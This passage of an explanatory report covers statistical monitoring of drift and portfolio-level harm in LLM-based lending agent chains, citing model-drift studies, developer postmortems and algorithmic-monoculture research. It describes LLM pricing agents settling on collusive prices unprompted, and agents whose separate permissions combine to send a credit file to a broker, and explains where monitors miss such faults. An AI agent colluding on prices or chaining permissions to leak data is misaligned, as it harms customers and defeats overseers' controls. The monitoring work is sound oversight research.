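A chain built on language models can decide the same application differently on different runs, so a single refusal is weak evidence of whether its behaviour has changed. Suppose the lender's chain used to approve a certain borderline application in 8 runs out of 10 and now approves it in 5. The chain could have refused the application in either period, and a reviewer who reads the trace of a refusal may find working tools, permitted steps and a truthful reason, because only the frequency of refusals has changed. Statisticians therefore compare how often the chain does something now with how often it did so in a reference period, such as the month after the chain was approved for use.

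An early study of this kind, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 638 characters to 4. Both models are obsolete, but the comparison is still a good template. It also shows that the choice of questions matters, because the June version of GPT-4 called most primes composite, and a test with fewer primes would probably have shown a smaller fall.

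### Applicants, chain or scorer

The lender's approval rate can fall without any change in the chain. Suppose 80% of applicants are salaried and 20% are self-employed, and the chain approves 65% of the salaried and 40% of the self-employed, or 60% overall. If the self-employed share doubles to 40%, the overall rate falls to 55% even though the rate for each group stays the same. The lender can discover this by comparing approval rates within each group.

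A change in the scoring instrument can also shift the results, just as a new method of marking letters can change the fidelity rate. If a supplier's update makes a judge model stricter, the share of refusal letters it counts as clear might fall from 92% to 85% even though the letters are as clear as before.

Only a change in the chain's response to the same cases counts as behaviour drift. A new model, an edited prompt or a changed tool can cause it overnight. It can also build up slowly in agents that run for a long time, because their earlier output becomes part of their later input. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, describes three forms of this gradual change:

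- Semantic drift moves the output away from the original intent, as when an agent's financial reports slowly come to stress opportunities over risks.
- Coordination drift makes agents work together less well, for example because the agent that hands out work favours some of the others.
- Behavioural drift, in Rath's narrower sense, is a new way of working, such as storing intermediate results in the chat history instead of the proper memory tool.

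The lender's decision agents probably start afresh with each application, so they accumulate less history than an assistant that keeps one conversation open for weeks. Authorisation drift is different from all of these forms because it happens within a single task.

### Fixed cases and live traffic

To tell these causes apart, the lender needs a fixed test set as well as its live figures. It could store 500 past applications with everything the chain received at the time, including the bureau's replies, and run them through the current chain every week. The applicants never change, so a lasting change in the decisions must come from the chain. For measures that depend on a judge model, the lender could also keep a few hundred old letters and have the judge score them again.

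| Cause | Results on fixed cases | Live results | New scores for old letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people apply | Steady | Move | Steady |
| The chain responds differently | Move | Move | Steady |
| The judge model has changed | Move | Move | Move |

The table is reliable only if one thing changes at a time and the fixed cases resemble the live ones. If live approvals fall for every type of applicant while the fixed results stay steady, the test set may lack the cases that now go wrong, or the tests may run on different computers from the live chain and so miss the fault. The lender should therefore send the fixed cases through the live service, with payments and letters switched off for those cases, and add recent cases to a second set without altering the first.

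### Replaying old cases with one part swapped

Once the lender knows that the chain has changed, it can replay the stored cases, swapping one component at a time. Suppose the supplier updated the model and the lender edited its prompt in spring, and approvals of borderline applications then fell from 40% to 31%. The lender runs 500 borderline cases through four versions of the decision agent, keeping the bureau's replies fixed.

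| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% approved | 40% approved |
| New model | 32% approved | 31% approved |

The model accounts for almost the whole fall. The lender needs all four versions because swapping each part alone would miss faults that appear only when two changes are combined.

Replay also needs fewer cases than comparing two months' applicants, because each case serves as its own control. If the approval rate falls from 40% to 31%, that means 45 fewer approvals in 500 cases. If the two groups of 500 contained different people, chance would typically shift that difference by about 15. If the same 500 cases went through both versions, and 50 changed from approval to refusal while 5 changed the other way, chance would typically shift it by only about 7. Replay depends on the supplier still offering the old model. Otherwise, the lender has only the decisions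 it stored at the time.

OpenAI engineers ran a search of this kind in October 2025, after users complained that the coding agent Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team ran evaluations across software versions, hardware types and two months of prompt changes, and with web search switched on. The prompts and the web search had done no harm. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the team removed it. A separate bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

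The team found no single large cause. Part of the problem was that people were connecting more tools to Codex over time. More sessions also involved compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each compaction. This is evidence for the slow build-up Rath describes, at least within a single session.

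### How many traces a comparison needs

Rare faults take a lot of reading to measure. Suppose reviewers want to know whether the share of runs that break a policy has risen from 1% to 2%. They accept a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling (the power). The usual formula for the number of traces in each period is

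$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

With $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.02$, this gives about 2,300 traces each before and after the change. At ten minutes a trace, reviewers would need about 380 hours for each period. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes only about 280 traces in each period, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

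The formula holds only if the traces are independent. If one faulty server handles a whole morning's applications, their errors are correlated, and 2,300 traces carry less information than 2,300 independent ones would. Statistical monitoring therefore takes much less work for things that software can count in every run, such as approvals, tool calls and stated reasons, than for things that people have to judge.

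### Comparing whole distributions

An approval rate can stay the same while the decisions behind it change. Suppose the chain used to approve 60% of applications, refuse 25% for low income and refuse 15% for poor credit history. It still approves 60%, but now refuses 15% for low income and 25% for poor credit history.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between two such sets of frequencies, $P$ and $Q$. It compares each with their average, $M$:

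$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}.$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ puts the result between 0, for identical frequencies, and 1, for sets with no category in common. In the example, the approvals contribute nothing and the two kinds of refusal contribute equally, giving a result of about 0.018. This is small, but with 330 decisions a day, chance alone would push the figure above 0.003 on only about one day in twenty. The lender has to calculate that limit for its own volume, because smaller samples produce larger distances by chance.

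De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues built their drift indicator from this measure and tested it in a simulation published in September 2026. The simulation ran 200 episodes of 300 steps each, with 400 decisions per step spread over eight categories, one of them prohibited. Half the episodes had no drift. In the other half, decisions shifted among the seven harmless categories for 70 steps, then the share of prohibited actions began to rise from about 1% towards 35%. A share above 10% counted as a violation.

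The distribution monitor warned a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. Both monitors' thresholds allowed false alarms in at most 5% of clean episodes, and both eventually separated drifted episodes from clean ones perfectly.

The 65-step lead depends heavily on the simulation's design. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues made the drift appear first in harmless categories, where only the distribution monitor could detect it, and chose how long that phase lasted. If prohibited actions had risen from the start, the monitor would not have had such a lead. The simulated agents were also simple formulas instead of language models. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept these limits and propose field trials comparing the monitor with older statistical methods, which might do just as well.

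The measure also misses any harm that leaves the chosen frequencies unchanged. In the earlier example of the bureau that reversed its credit score, if exactly half of all applicants passed before the reversal, half still pass after it. The distance between the two sets of decisions is therefore zero, even though nearly every decision is now wrong. Adding categories, such as approvals in each income range, would reveal some of these cases, but somebody has to think of the right categories first.

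### Small changes that persist

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects a modest change by adding up small daily shortfalls. Suppose 50 borderline applications arrive each day and the chain normally approves 20 of them. If the approval rate falls to 31%, it will approve about 15 or 16. Chance typically moves the daily count by 3.5 anyway, so one such day is unremarkable. The chart tracks

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\mu_0 - x_t) - k\bigr),$$

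where $x_t$ is the day's approvals, $\mu_0$ is the expected number and $k$ is an allowance for noise, usually half the change the lender wants to catch. Here $\mu_0$ is 20 and $k$ is 2.25. The lender investigates when $S_t$ passes a limit, say 14.

Suppose six days bring 16, 14, 17, 13, 15 and 16 approvals. The sum rises to 1.75, 5.5, 6.25, 11, 13.75 and then 15.5, which triggers the alarm on the sixth day. Only the 13 might have worried anyone, and a count that low occurs by chance about once in five weeks. With these settings, the chart takes about a week to detect the fall and gives a false alarm roughly every 1,000 days. A rule that considered each day separately, with false alarms about as rare, would take around a month to detect the same fall.

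A CUSUM chart will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some decisions, such as suspending the chain, call for a firmer limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. An ordinary significance test provides that limit only if the lender runs it once. If the lender retests all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

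A sequential test based on a likelihood ratio avoids this problem. Let $x_i$ be 1 if reviewed trace $i$ breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. To test whether the violation rate has risen from 1% to 2%, the lender calculates

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{0.02^{x_i}\; 0.98^{\,1-x_i}}{0.01^{x_i}\; 0.99^{\,1-x_i}}.$$

$E_n$ starts at 1. Each violation doubles it, and each clean trace shrinks it by about 1%. If the true rate is still 1% or less, $E_n$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 in a game that is fair at best. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a gambler ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The lender can therefore check daily, or after every trace, and sound the alarm at 20 with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

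If the rate has already doubled when the test starts, the alarm comes after roughly 800 reviewed traces on average. That is fewer than 2,300 because the test treats the old rate as known and checks only for a rise. If the rate doubles later, detection takes longer, because a run of clean months first drives $E_n$ close to zero. The lender can restart the test every month, but each restart brings its own 5% risk.

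### Many agents and many measures

The number of false alarms grows with the number of tests. If the lender grows to 50 agents, tracks 20 measures for each and tests them all every week at the 5% level, it runs 1,000 tests a week. On average, about 50 of these will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. Because the agents share a model and a bureau, the false alarms may come in clusters, with a few one week and a hundred the next, which looks much like a real fault.

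The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has to reach the 0.005% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week to at most 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. To tell a 2% violation rate from 1% at that level, with the same power, reviewers would need about 7,100 traces in each period instead of 2,300.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates some false alarms but limits their share. It ranks the $m$ test results by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed, and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

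$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q.$$

The lender then investigates the $k$ results with the smallest p-values. With $q$ at 10% and 1,000 tests, it would investigate 30 results if the thirtieth smallest p-value were no more than 0.003, and could expect about 3 of them to be false alarms. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones.

Running fewer tests is often better still. When all 50 agents use the same model, the lender can pool their decisions, run one test for each measure, and look at individual agents if a pooled test raises an alarm. Pooling would miss a fault in one agent, so the lender still needs some checks on each.

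### The Agent Drift index

Rath's Agent Stability Index is a weighted average of 12 components, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable. Consistency of responses carries 30% of the weight, tool use and coordination between agents 25% each, and behavioural boundaries, which include how often people have to intervene, 20%. The index covers a moving window of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

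Combining the measures into a single index avoids the problem of multiple testing, but it can hide a serious fault. Each tool measure has about 8% of the weight, so if an agent's choice of tools changed completely while everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall only to about 0.92. If all three tool measures dropped to zero, the index would be exactly 0.75, still too high to trigger an alarm. The lender would learn more from 12 separate charts, corrected for multiple testing.

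In Rath's simulations, task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, and people have to intervene about three times as often. Rath modelled 847 workflows and generated the labels for correct answers synthetically. The paper's discussion of limitations mentions data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months, which could suggest live systems, but the methods section describes simulated workflows and equivalent time spans. The figures therefore depend on what Rath assumed about how agents degrade, and they don't show how often or how badly real chains drift. The same applies to the results for the proposed remedies, such as reminding an agent of examples from its early work, which cut simulated drift by 70%.

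### Mapping agents by their answers

Many agents answer in free text, which doesn't fall into neat categories. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025), which also appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, proposes a method for such agents called the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS). The method needs only the questions and answers, so a lender could apply it to a supplier's agent without access to its internal workings.

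The tester puts the same questions to every agent on several dates and repeats each question many times. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and averages the repeats. It then places every agent on a map once for each date, so that agents with similar answers lie close together. The distance between an agent's positions on two dates measures how much it has changed. To test whether chance could explain the move, the software pools the agent's answers from both dates, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups and measures the distance between the groups. If the real distance is larger than almost all the distances from shuffling, the agent has changed.

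Bridgeford and Helm tried this on 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Each agent was the same small language model with access to one politician's real tweets up to a given date. At 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, every agent answered 100 questions each on public health, general politics and sweets, answering each one 25 times. On public health, the four sharpest shifts fell within the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The correlation between the size of a shift and its closeness to that period was 0.51 for public health, 0.34 for politics and 0.01 for sweets.

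The questions about sweets are the best part of the design because they show how much the answers change for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. The agents changed to some extent on every topic, so a test for any change at all may nearly always be positive. The lender would do better to test whether an agent has changed more on credit decisions than on control questions. The evidence from Congress is also limited, because with only 13 intervals between the dates, the gap between 0.51 for public health and 0.34 for politics could easily be due to chance.

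In simulations where nothing had changed, the test for a single agent gave false alarms 5% to 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A variant that splits the answers into separate sets roughly corrects this but is slightly less sensitive. The test for a whole group of agents stayed close to 5% in most settings and needs far less computing, so it is the natural choice for the lender's 20 decision agents.

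TDKPS detects a change without identifying the component behind it, so the lender would still have to replay cases with parts swapped. Its results depend on the questions asked, and Bridgeford and Helm admit that nobody has good rules for choosing enough of them. It treats every answer as independent, so it doesn't yet suit agents that remember earlier conversations. With 100 fictional applications and 25 repeats, the lender's 20 agents would also have to make 50,000 decisions on each test date, which is five months of ordinary work.

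### Losses of quality that developers missed

Even AI developers, who have more data and more statisticians than any lender, miss changes in their own products. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September of that year. One began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

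The small share of requests misrouted at first helps to explain the delay. Suppose 5% of answers are poor when requests are routed correctly, and 50% are poor when they are misrouted. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then raises the overall rate of poor answers from 5% to about 5.4%, and detecting that rise would take about 60,000 scored answers in each period. Misrouting 16% raises the rate to about 12%, which about 230 answers in each period would be enough to detect. Anthropic said the early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation.

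The evaluations failed partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its final answer can be right despite earlier errors. Users whose first request went to the wrong server were also likely to stay there, so a few people had a terrible experience while the average hardly moved. The lender should therefore look at the worst-affected groups of runs, for example by server, software version or hour, as well as the average. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

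The next spring brought a similar failure. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It had measured slightly lower quality in tests and accepted the trade, but users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
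- On 26 March, it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the agent to write less. Together with other prompt changes, this made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

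Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's usual evaluations hadn't detected the harm from the new instruction in several weeks of testing. Engineers found it by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that meant a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably with separate sets of questions would take about 2,900 questions for each version. Some staff also used different builds from the public, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the memory bug during testing. These are good reasons to run fixed cases through exactly the system that customers use.

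Users noticed before the developers in both years, but a lender can't rely on complaints. A programmer can see that code is broken, while a refused applicant rarely knows that last month's chain would have approved her. The lender can instead count what its agents do before they reach a decision. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, working outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic hasn't confirmed all of her findings, and a change in the work itself could produce a similar shift. But the lender could use its own traces to count how many documents a decision agent opens before it decides. If the average falls from five to three in the week after a model update, the lender has reason to replay old cases immediately, long before missed repayments could show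 that the loans were bad.

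## The case for judging outcomes across the whole portfolio

Statistical monitoring compares a chain with its own past, so it can't find a harm that was already there when the lender approved the chain. If applicants with thin credit files got too few loans in the reference month and get equally few now, monitoring detects no drift. Fair-lending researchers therefore look at how many loans each group gets from all the agents together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a lender's risk under US fair-lending law can depend on its overall pattern of outcomes, even if every component passed its own checks.

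### Equal treatment and unequal approval rates

A penalty for uncertainty can separate equally good borrowers, as it did with the two applicants whom the model rated at 640. The full counterexample applies the same penalty to two groups. Both have the same distribution of true creditworthiness, but the lender measures one less precisely because its members have thin credit files. The local check still tests only whether equal scores got equal decisions, which a fixed threshold guarantees.

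With threshold $\tau$, penalty weight $\lambda$ and uncertainty $s$, an applicant gets a loan when

$$\text{estimate} \ge \tau + \lambda s.$$

The right-hand side is higher for people with thin files, so they need higher estimates to pass. In an invented example, true scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.45. The uncertainty is 0.30 for people with long credit histories and 0.65 for people with thin files.

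| Penalty weight | Estimate needed, long history | Approved | Estimate needed, thin file | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 60% | 0.45 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 42% | 0.645 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 26% | 0.84 | 4% |

At a weight of 0.3, 1,000 people with long histories get about 420 loans, while 1,000 equally creditworthy people with thin files get about 230. Every local check passes in every row.

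The size of the gap depends on how accurate the estimates are. The table assumes that they match true creditworthiness, so the penalty alone causes the difference. If the estimates also had random errors as large as the stated uncertainty, many thin-file applicants would pass the approval threshold because their estimates were too high. The approval rates would then be about 46% and 42%, which nearly closes the gap, but many of the loans would go to applicants whose true creditworthiness was too low.

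An agent working alone would produce the same gap, so the proof is about what the local check leaves out and doesn't depend on agents influencing one another.

### The thin-file simulation

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues then let the penalty grow. They simulated 200 decision-making components, which were simple formulas rather than language models, for 400 steps and repeated the simulation with 20 sets of random numbers. The uncertainties were 0.30 and 0.65, as in the table. All the components received the same signal about losses on the loan portfolio and responded by raising their penalty weights. The weights started at about 0.3 and rose by about 0.012 per step, a rate that doubles the starting weight in about 25 steps.

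The collective constraint allowed a gap in approval rates of at most 0.05, or 5 percentage points. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues chose this figure for the simulation, and it isn't a legal limit. With local checks alone, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.41, even though no component failed its check. In a second version, software monitored the gap across the whole population. Whenever it exceeded 0.05, the software cut the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction in proportion to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052.

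Both results were predictable. The components almost always raised their penalties, so the gap was bound to widen, and the containment software had immediate access to the exact gap and each applicant's group. A real lender would have to estimate the gap from late and incomplete data, and would lose some business whenever it restricted its agents. The simulation's designers acknowledge that it leaves out both problems.

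### Six types of failure

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the general problem non-compositionality, meaning that a system can fail to comply even when each of its parts complies. They divide it into six types, which the table illustrates with invented examples from lending.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Acceptable parts give an unacceptable total | Thin-file applicants get fewer loans than equally creditworthy people |
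| Interaction | Agents respond strategically to one another | Two lenders' pricing agents match every cut in interest rates at once, so neither gains by cutting |
| Shared environment | Agents react to the same signal without coordinating | News of job losses in a town makes every decision agent cautious, and nobody there can borrow |
| Cross-agent information | Something spreads through shared memory or messages | One agent records a suspicion of fraud, and the others treat it as a fact |
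| Control | Valid permissions combine into an unauthorised chain | One agent may read credit files and another may send e-mail, so a broker receives a file |
| Accountability | Nobody can answer for the joint result | The owners of the data, the score and the letters each show that their part worked, and nobody owns the gap |

The types overlap. The thin-file simulation belongs to both the first and the third, because a shared signal drives up the penalties. The types also need different remedies. Rules about whole sequences of actions can stop the e-mail to the broker, and the lender can fix the last example by making someone responsible for the approval gap. The first three types are the main ones that require someone to add up outcomes across many decisions.

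### Why small shared errors matter

With many agents at work, a manager might expect their mistakes to cancel out. They do so only if the mistakes are independent. If the errors of $n$ agents each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of the total error is

$$n\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)r].$$

The term in brackets is the factor by which correlation between the agents' errors multiplies the variance of the total, compared with independent errors. For 200 agents and a correlation of only 0.05, it is 10.95. Suppose each agent typically misjudges its monthly loan losses by 10,000. The total would typically be off by about 468,000 with that correlation, compared with about 141,000 if the errors were independent.

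Nobody would notice such a weak correlation by comparing two agents, because detecting it reliably takes about 3,100 shared cases. Adding agents hardly helps, because these 200 already give the same protection as 18 independent ones, and no number of agents with this correlation could protect better than 20 independent ones. The lender has only 20 decision agents, but they share a model and a credit bureau, so their correlation may be far above 0.05. At 0.5, the variance of their total error would also be more than ten times as large as if their errors were independent.

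This formula covers random errors. A bias that all the agents share, such as the penalty for thin files, doesn't cancel at all.

### Mistakes that language models share

The evidence from real markets in the rest of this section comes from classifiers, pricing software and price forecasts, not AI agents. Agents are still new in finance, and *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes the more autonomous ones as only now moving from prototype to early deployment. But researchers have tested the language models that such agents run on.

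In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A lender that buys its decision model from one supplier and its judge model from another may therefore get less independence than it expects.

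Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs. The errors of two typical models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. The method probably inflates this figure, because it compares every model with the same human ratings, so any quirk in those ratings looks like a shared error. But even a tenth of this figure would be more than the 0.05 in the example above.

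They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Commercial systems also fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied services that recognise speech, facial expressions or the mood of a text. On one speech test, three services failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If the failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, shared failure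 was more common than independence would predict.

Improvements mostly went to people who already had a service that worked. When one of the three services got better, on average only 10% of its gains were in cases where the other two had failed, although such cases made up 27% of the possible gains.

Part of the excess could come from cases that are hard for any system, because the independence baseline leaves out case difficulty by design. People also share failures. On a set of skin images, board-certified dermatologists were right and wrong on the same images more often than the models were.

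The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used models from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and one of the vendor's 555 classifiers then determined whether they were recommended. Many of the 1,746 positions shared a classifier. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average. If each of the ten positions had independently rejected people at that rate, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten.

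Even different classifiers drew on the same data. The vendor kept each person's game results for 330 days, and during that time one bad session could count against them at every employer. No single employer could see this, because each saw only its own rejections.

It is less clear how much of the 4% the shared vendor caused. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US firms, and found that the rejections in that experiment were almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally attractive, so few applicants were weak enough to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ more, so separate human recruiters would also turn down some of the same people.

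Economists and philosophers also disagree about how bad it is for many firms to use one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each firm that adopts it. Hedden and Raghavan later argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that a quick analogy with crops, where one disease can destroy a whole field, isn't enough to condemn shared algorithms.

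Kim and colleagues found that sharing one model had some benefits in a version of their job market where each firm hires one person. The applicants the model favoured got several offers and could choose the job they liked best. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a match about twice as likely when firms shared a model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Lending may offer less of this benefit, because a borrower who declines a credit offer doesn't free a place for somebody else as a job applicant does.

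### Petrol prices in Germany

Systems can fail in the same way without interacting, but harm can also arise because they respond to one another. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody published which stations used it, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing suddenly changed in at least two of four ways within four weeks, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. About 20% of stations met this test.

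Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in a summary of the work that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The study used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for the brand's encouragement, to separate the software's effect from other reasons a station might adopt it. Stations without local rivals had no significant gain. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated the overall effect at 9% and the effect of full adoption in two-station markets at 28%, so the estimates are sensitive to the analysis.

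After every station in a market had adopted a pricing program, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. A station then gains little by cutting its price, because its rivals respond before many drivers have switched. Each program can pursue its owner's profit without exchanging messages with the others, and a check on one station would find nothing wrong. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. The effect on margins is still good evidence that harm can be visible across a market without being visible at any one station.

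In the simulations in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents built on language models also quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it mentioned the sales a lower price could bring. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when the agents differ, for example in how much they value future profit. It also notes that real deployments are too recent to supply public data at scale, so nobody yet knows which result is closer to practice.

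### Zillow's losses in 2021

Zillow, a US property company, bought and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In November, the company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses for the next quarter, closed the business and announced it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices.

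Ordinary forecasting mistakes can lead to such a loss when the errors are shared. Suppose each forecast is typically off by 10%. If the errors were independent, the average error across 9,680 homes would typically be only about 0.1%, because overpayments would offset bargains. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.05, the average would typically be off by about 2.2%. Zillow's guardrail for the business's results was plus or minus 2 percentage points, according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire.

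A Bank of America study of more than 300 of Zillow's homes found that the company had vastly overpaid in some cities (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*). Checking by city might therefore have revealed the problem sooner than checking each house. But the public record doesn't show which checks Zillow ran or whether each purchase passed them, so the case is evidence of shared error, but not evidence that local checks failed. Limited capacity to renovate and resell homes also slowed Zillow's sales.

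### Whether a better local rule would be enough

One objection is that the thin-file example only shows a badly chosen check. The lender could replace it with a rule that sends anyone who fails only because of the penalty to a human reviewer. In the worked example, about 365 of every 1,000 thin-file applicants would go to review, and if the reviewers approved them all, the two groups' approval rates would be much closer. This rule would work without a monitor of the whole portfolio.

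That is true, but somebody has to know that the lender needs the rule. Caution about uncertain estimates is a sensible policy, and a check that people with equal scores get equal decisions sounds fair. The fault in combining them becomes obvious only when somebody compares approval rates for the two groups. The lender also has to repeat the comparison after the change, because the gap will return if the reviewers refuse most of the people they see.

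Even a stricter rule for each agent can fail. Suppose the lender requires every agent to approve both groups at the same rate. Agent A approves 70% of each group and agent B approves 30% of each, so both comply. But the intake agent sends complicated files to B, and thin files tend to be complicated, so applicants with thin files are approved less often overall.

| | Sent to A | Sent to B | Loans | Approval rate |
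|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with long histories | 800 | 200 | 560 + 60 | 62% |
| 1,000 with thin files | 200 | 800 | 140 + 240 | 38% |

The overall gap is 24 points, although neither agent has a gap. Unlike the original counterexample, this one depends on how the agents work together, because the gap is caused by a routing decision that neither approves nor refuses anyone.

Overall results can also look fair when results for some parts of the portfolio don't, so the lender can't rely on one grand total. Across all the positions in the hiring data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which US guidelines suggest possible discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin, and those positions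 had received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The lender therefore needs to compare the groups across all applications and again for each loan product, agent and route through the chain.

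## Whether aggregate harm can be detected in live data

Unlike the software in the thin-file simulation, a real lender has to estimate the approval gap from a limited number of decisions, often without knowing applicants' groups or whether the people it refused would have repaid. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set three conditions for monitoring to work outside a simulation: the harm must be expressible as a statistic, the agents' important actions must pass through points where software can restrict them, and the estimate must be early and accurate enough for someone to step in before serious harm. If a deployment fails these conditions, they would narrow their approach or drop it. Some kinds of aggregate harm meet the conditions much more easily than others.

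### From a worry to a test

The lender can turn its worry about thin files into a test in eight steps.

1. Name the harm: creditworthy people with thin files get too few loans.
2. Choose the population and the unit affected: everyone who applied, counted once each. A person who applies three times and fails each time is one person without a loan.
3. State the collective constraint: the two groups' approval rates may differ by at most 2 percentage points.
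4. Pick a window: one month, which brings in about 1,000 thin-file applicants.
5. Estimate the gap and its margin of error.
6. Compare it with a baseline, such as the gap when people made the decisions.
7. Find the cause.
8. Name who acts: one manager who can restrict the agents, and a deputy.

The lender should settle the first four steps before it looks at the data, because anyone who tries enough groups and time windows will find a gap by chance. For the last step, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues divide duties as banks usually do. The business that runs the agents is responsible for customer outcomes, risk staff challenge the measurements and oversee containment, and internal audit checks both independently.

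### Measures for four harms

The gap between two groups' approval rates is commonly measured as a difference or a ratio, and the lender should report both. Rates of 42% and 38% differ by 4 points and have a ratio of 0.90. Rates of 8% and 4% also differ by 4 points, but their ratio is 0.50, so the second group is half as likely as the first to get a loan.

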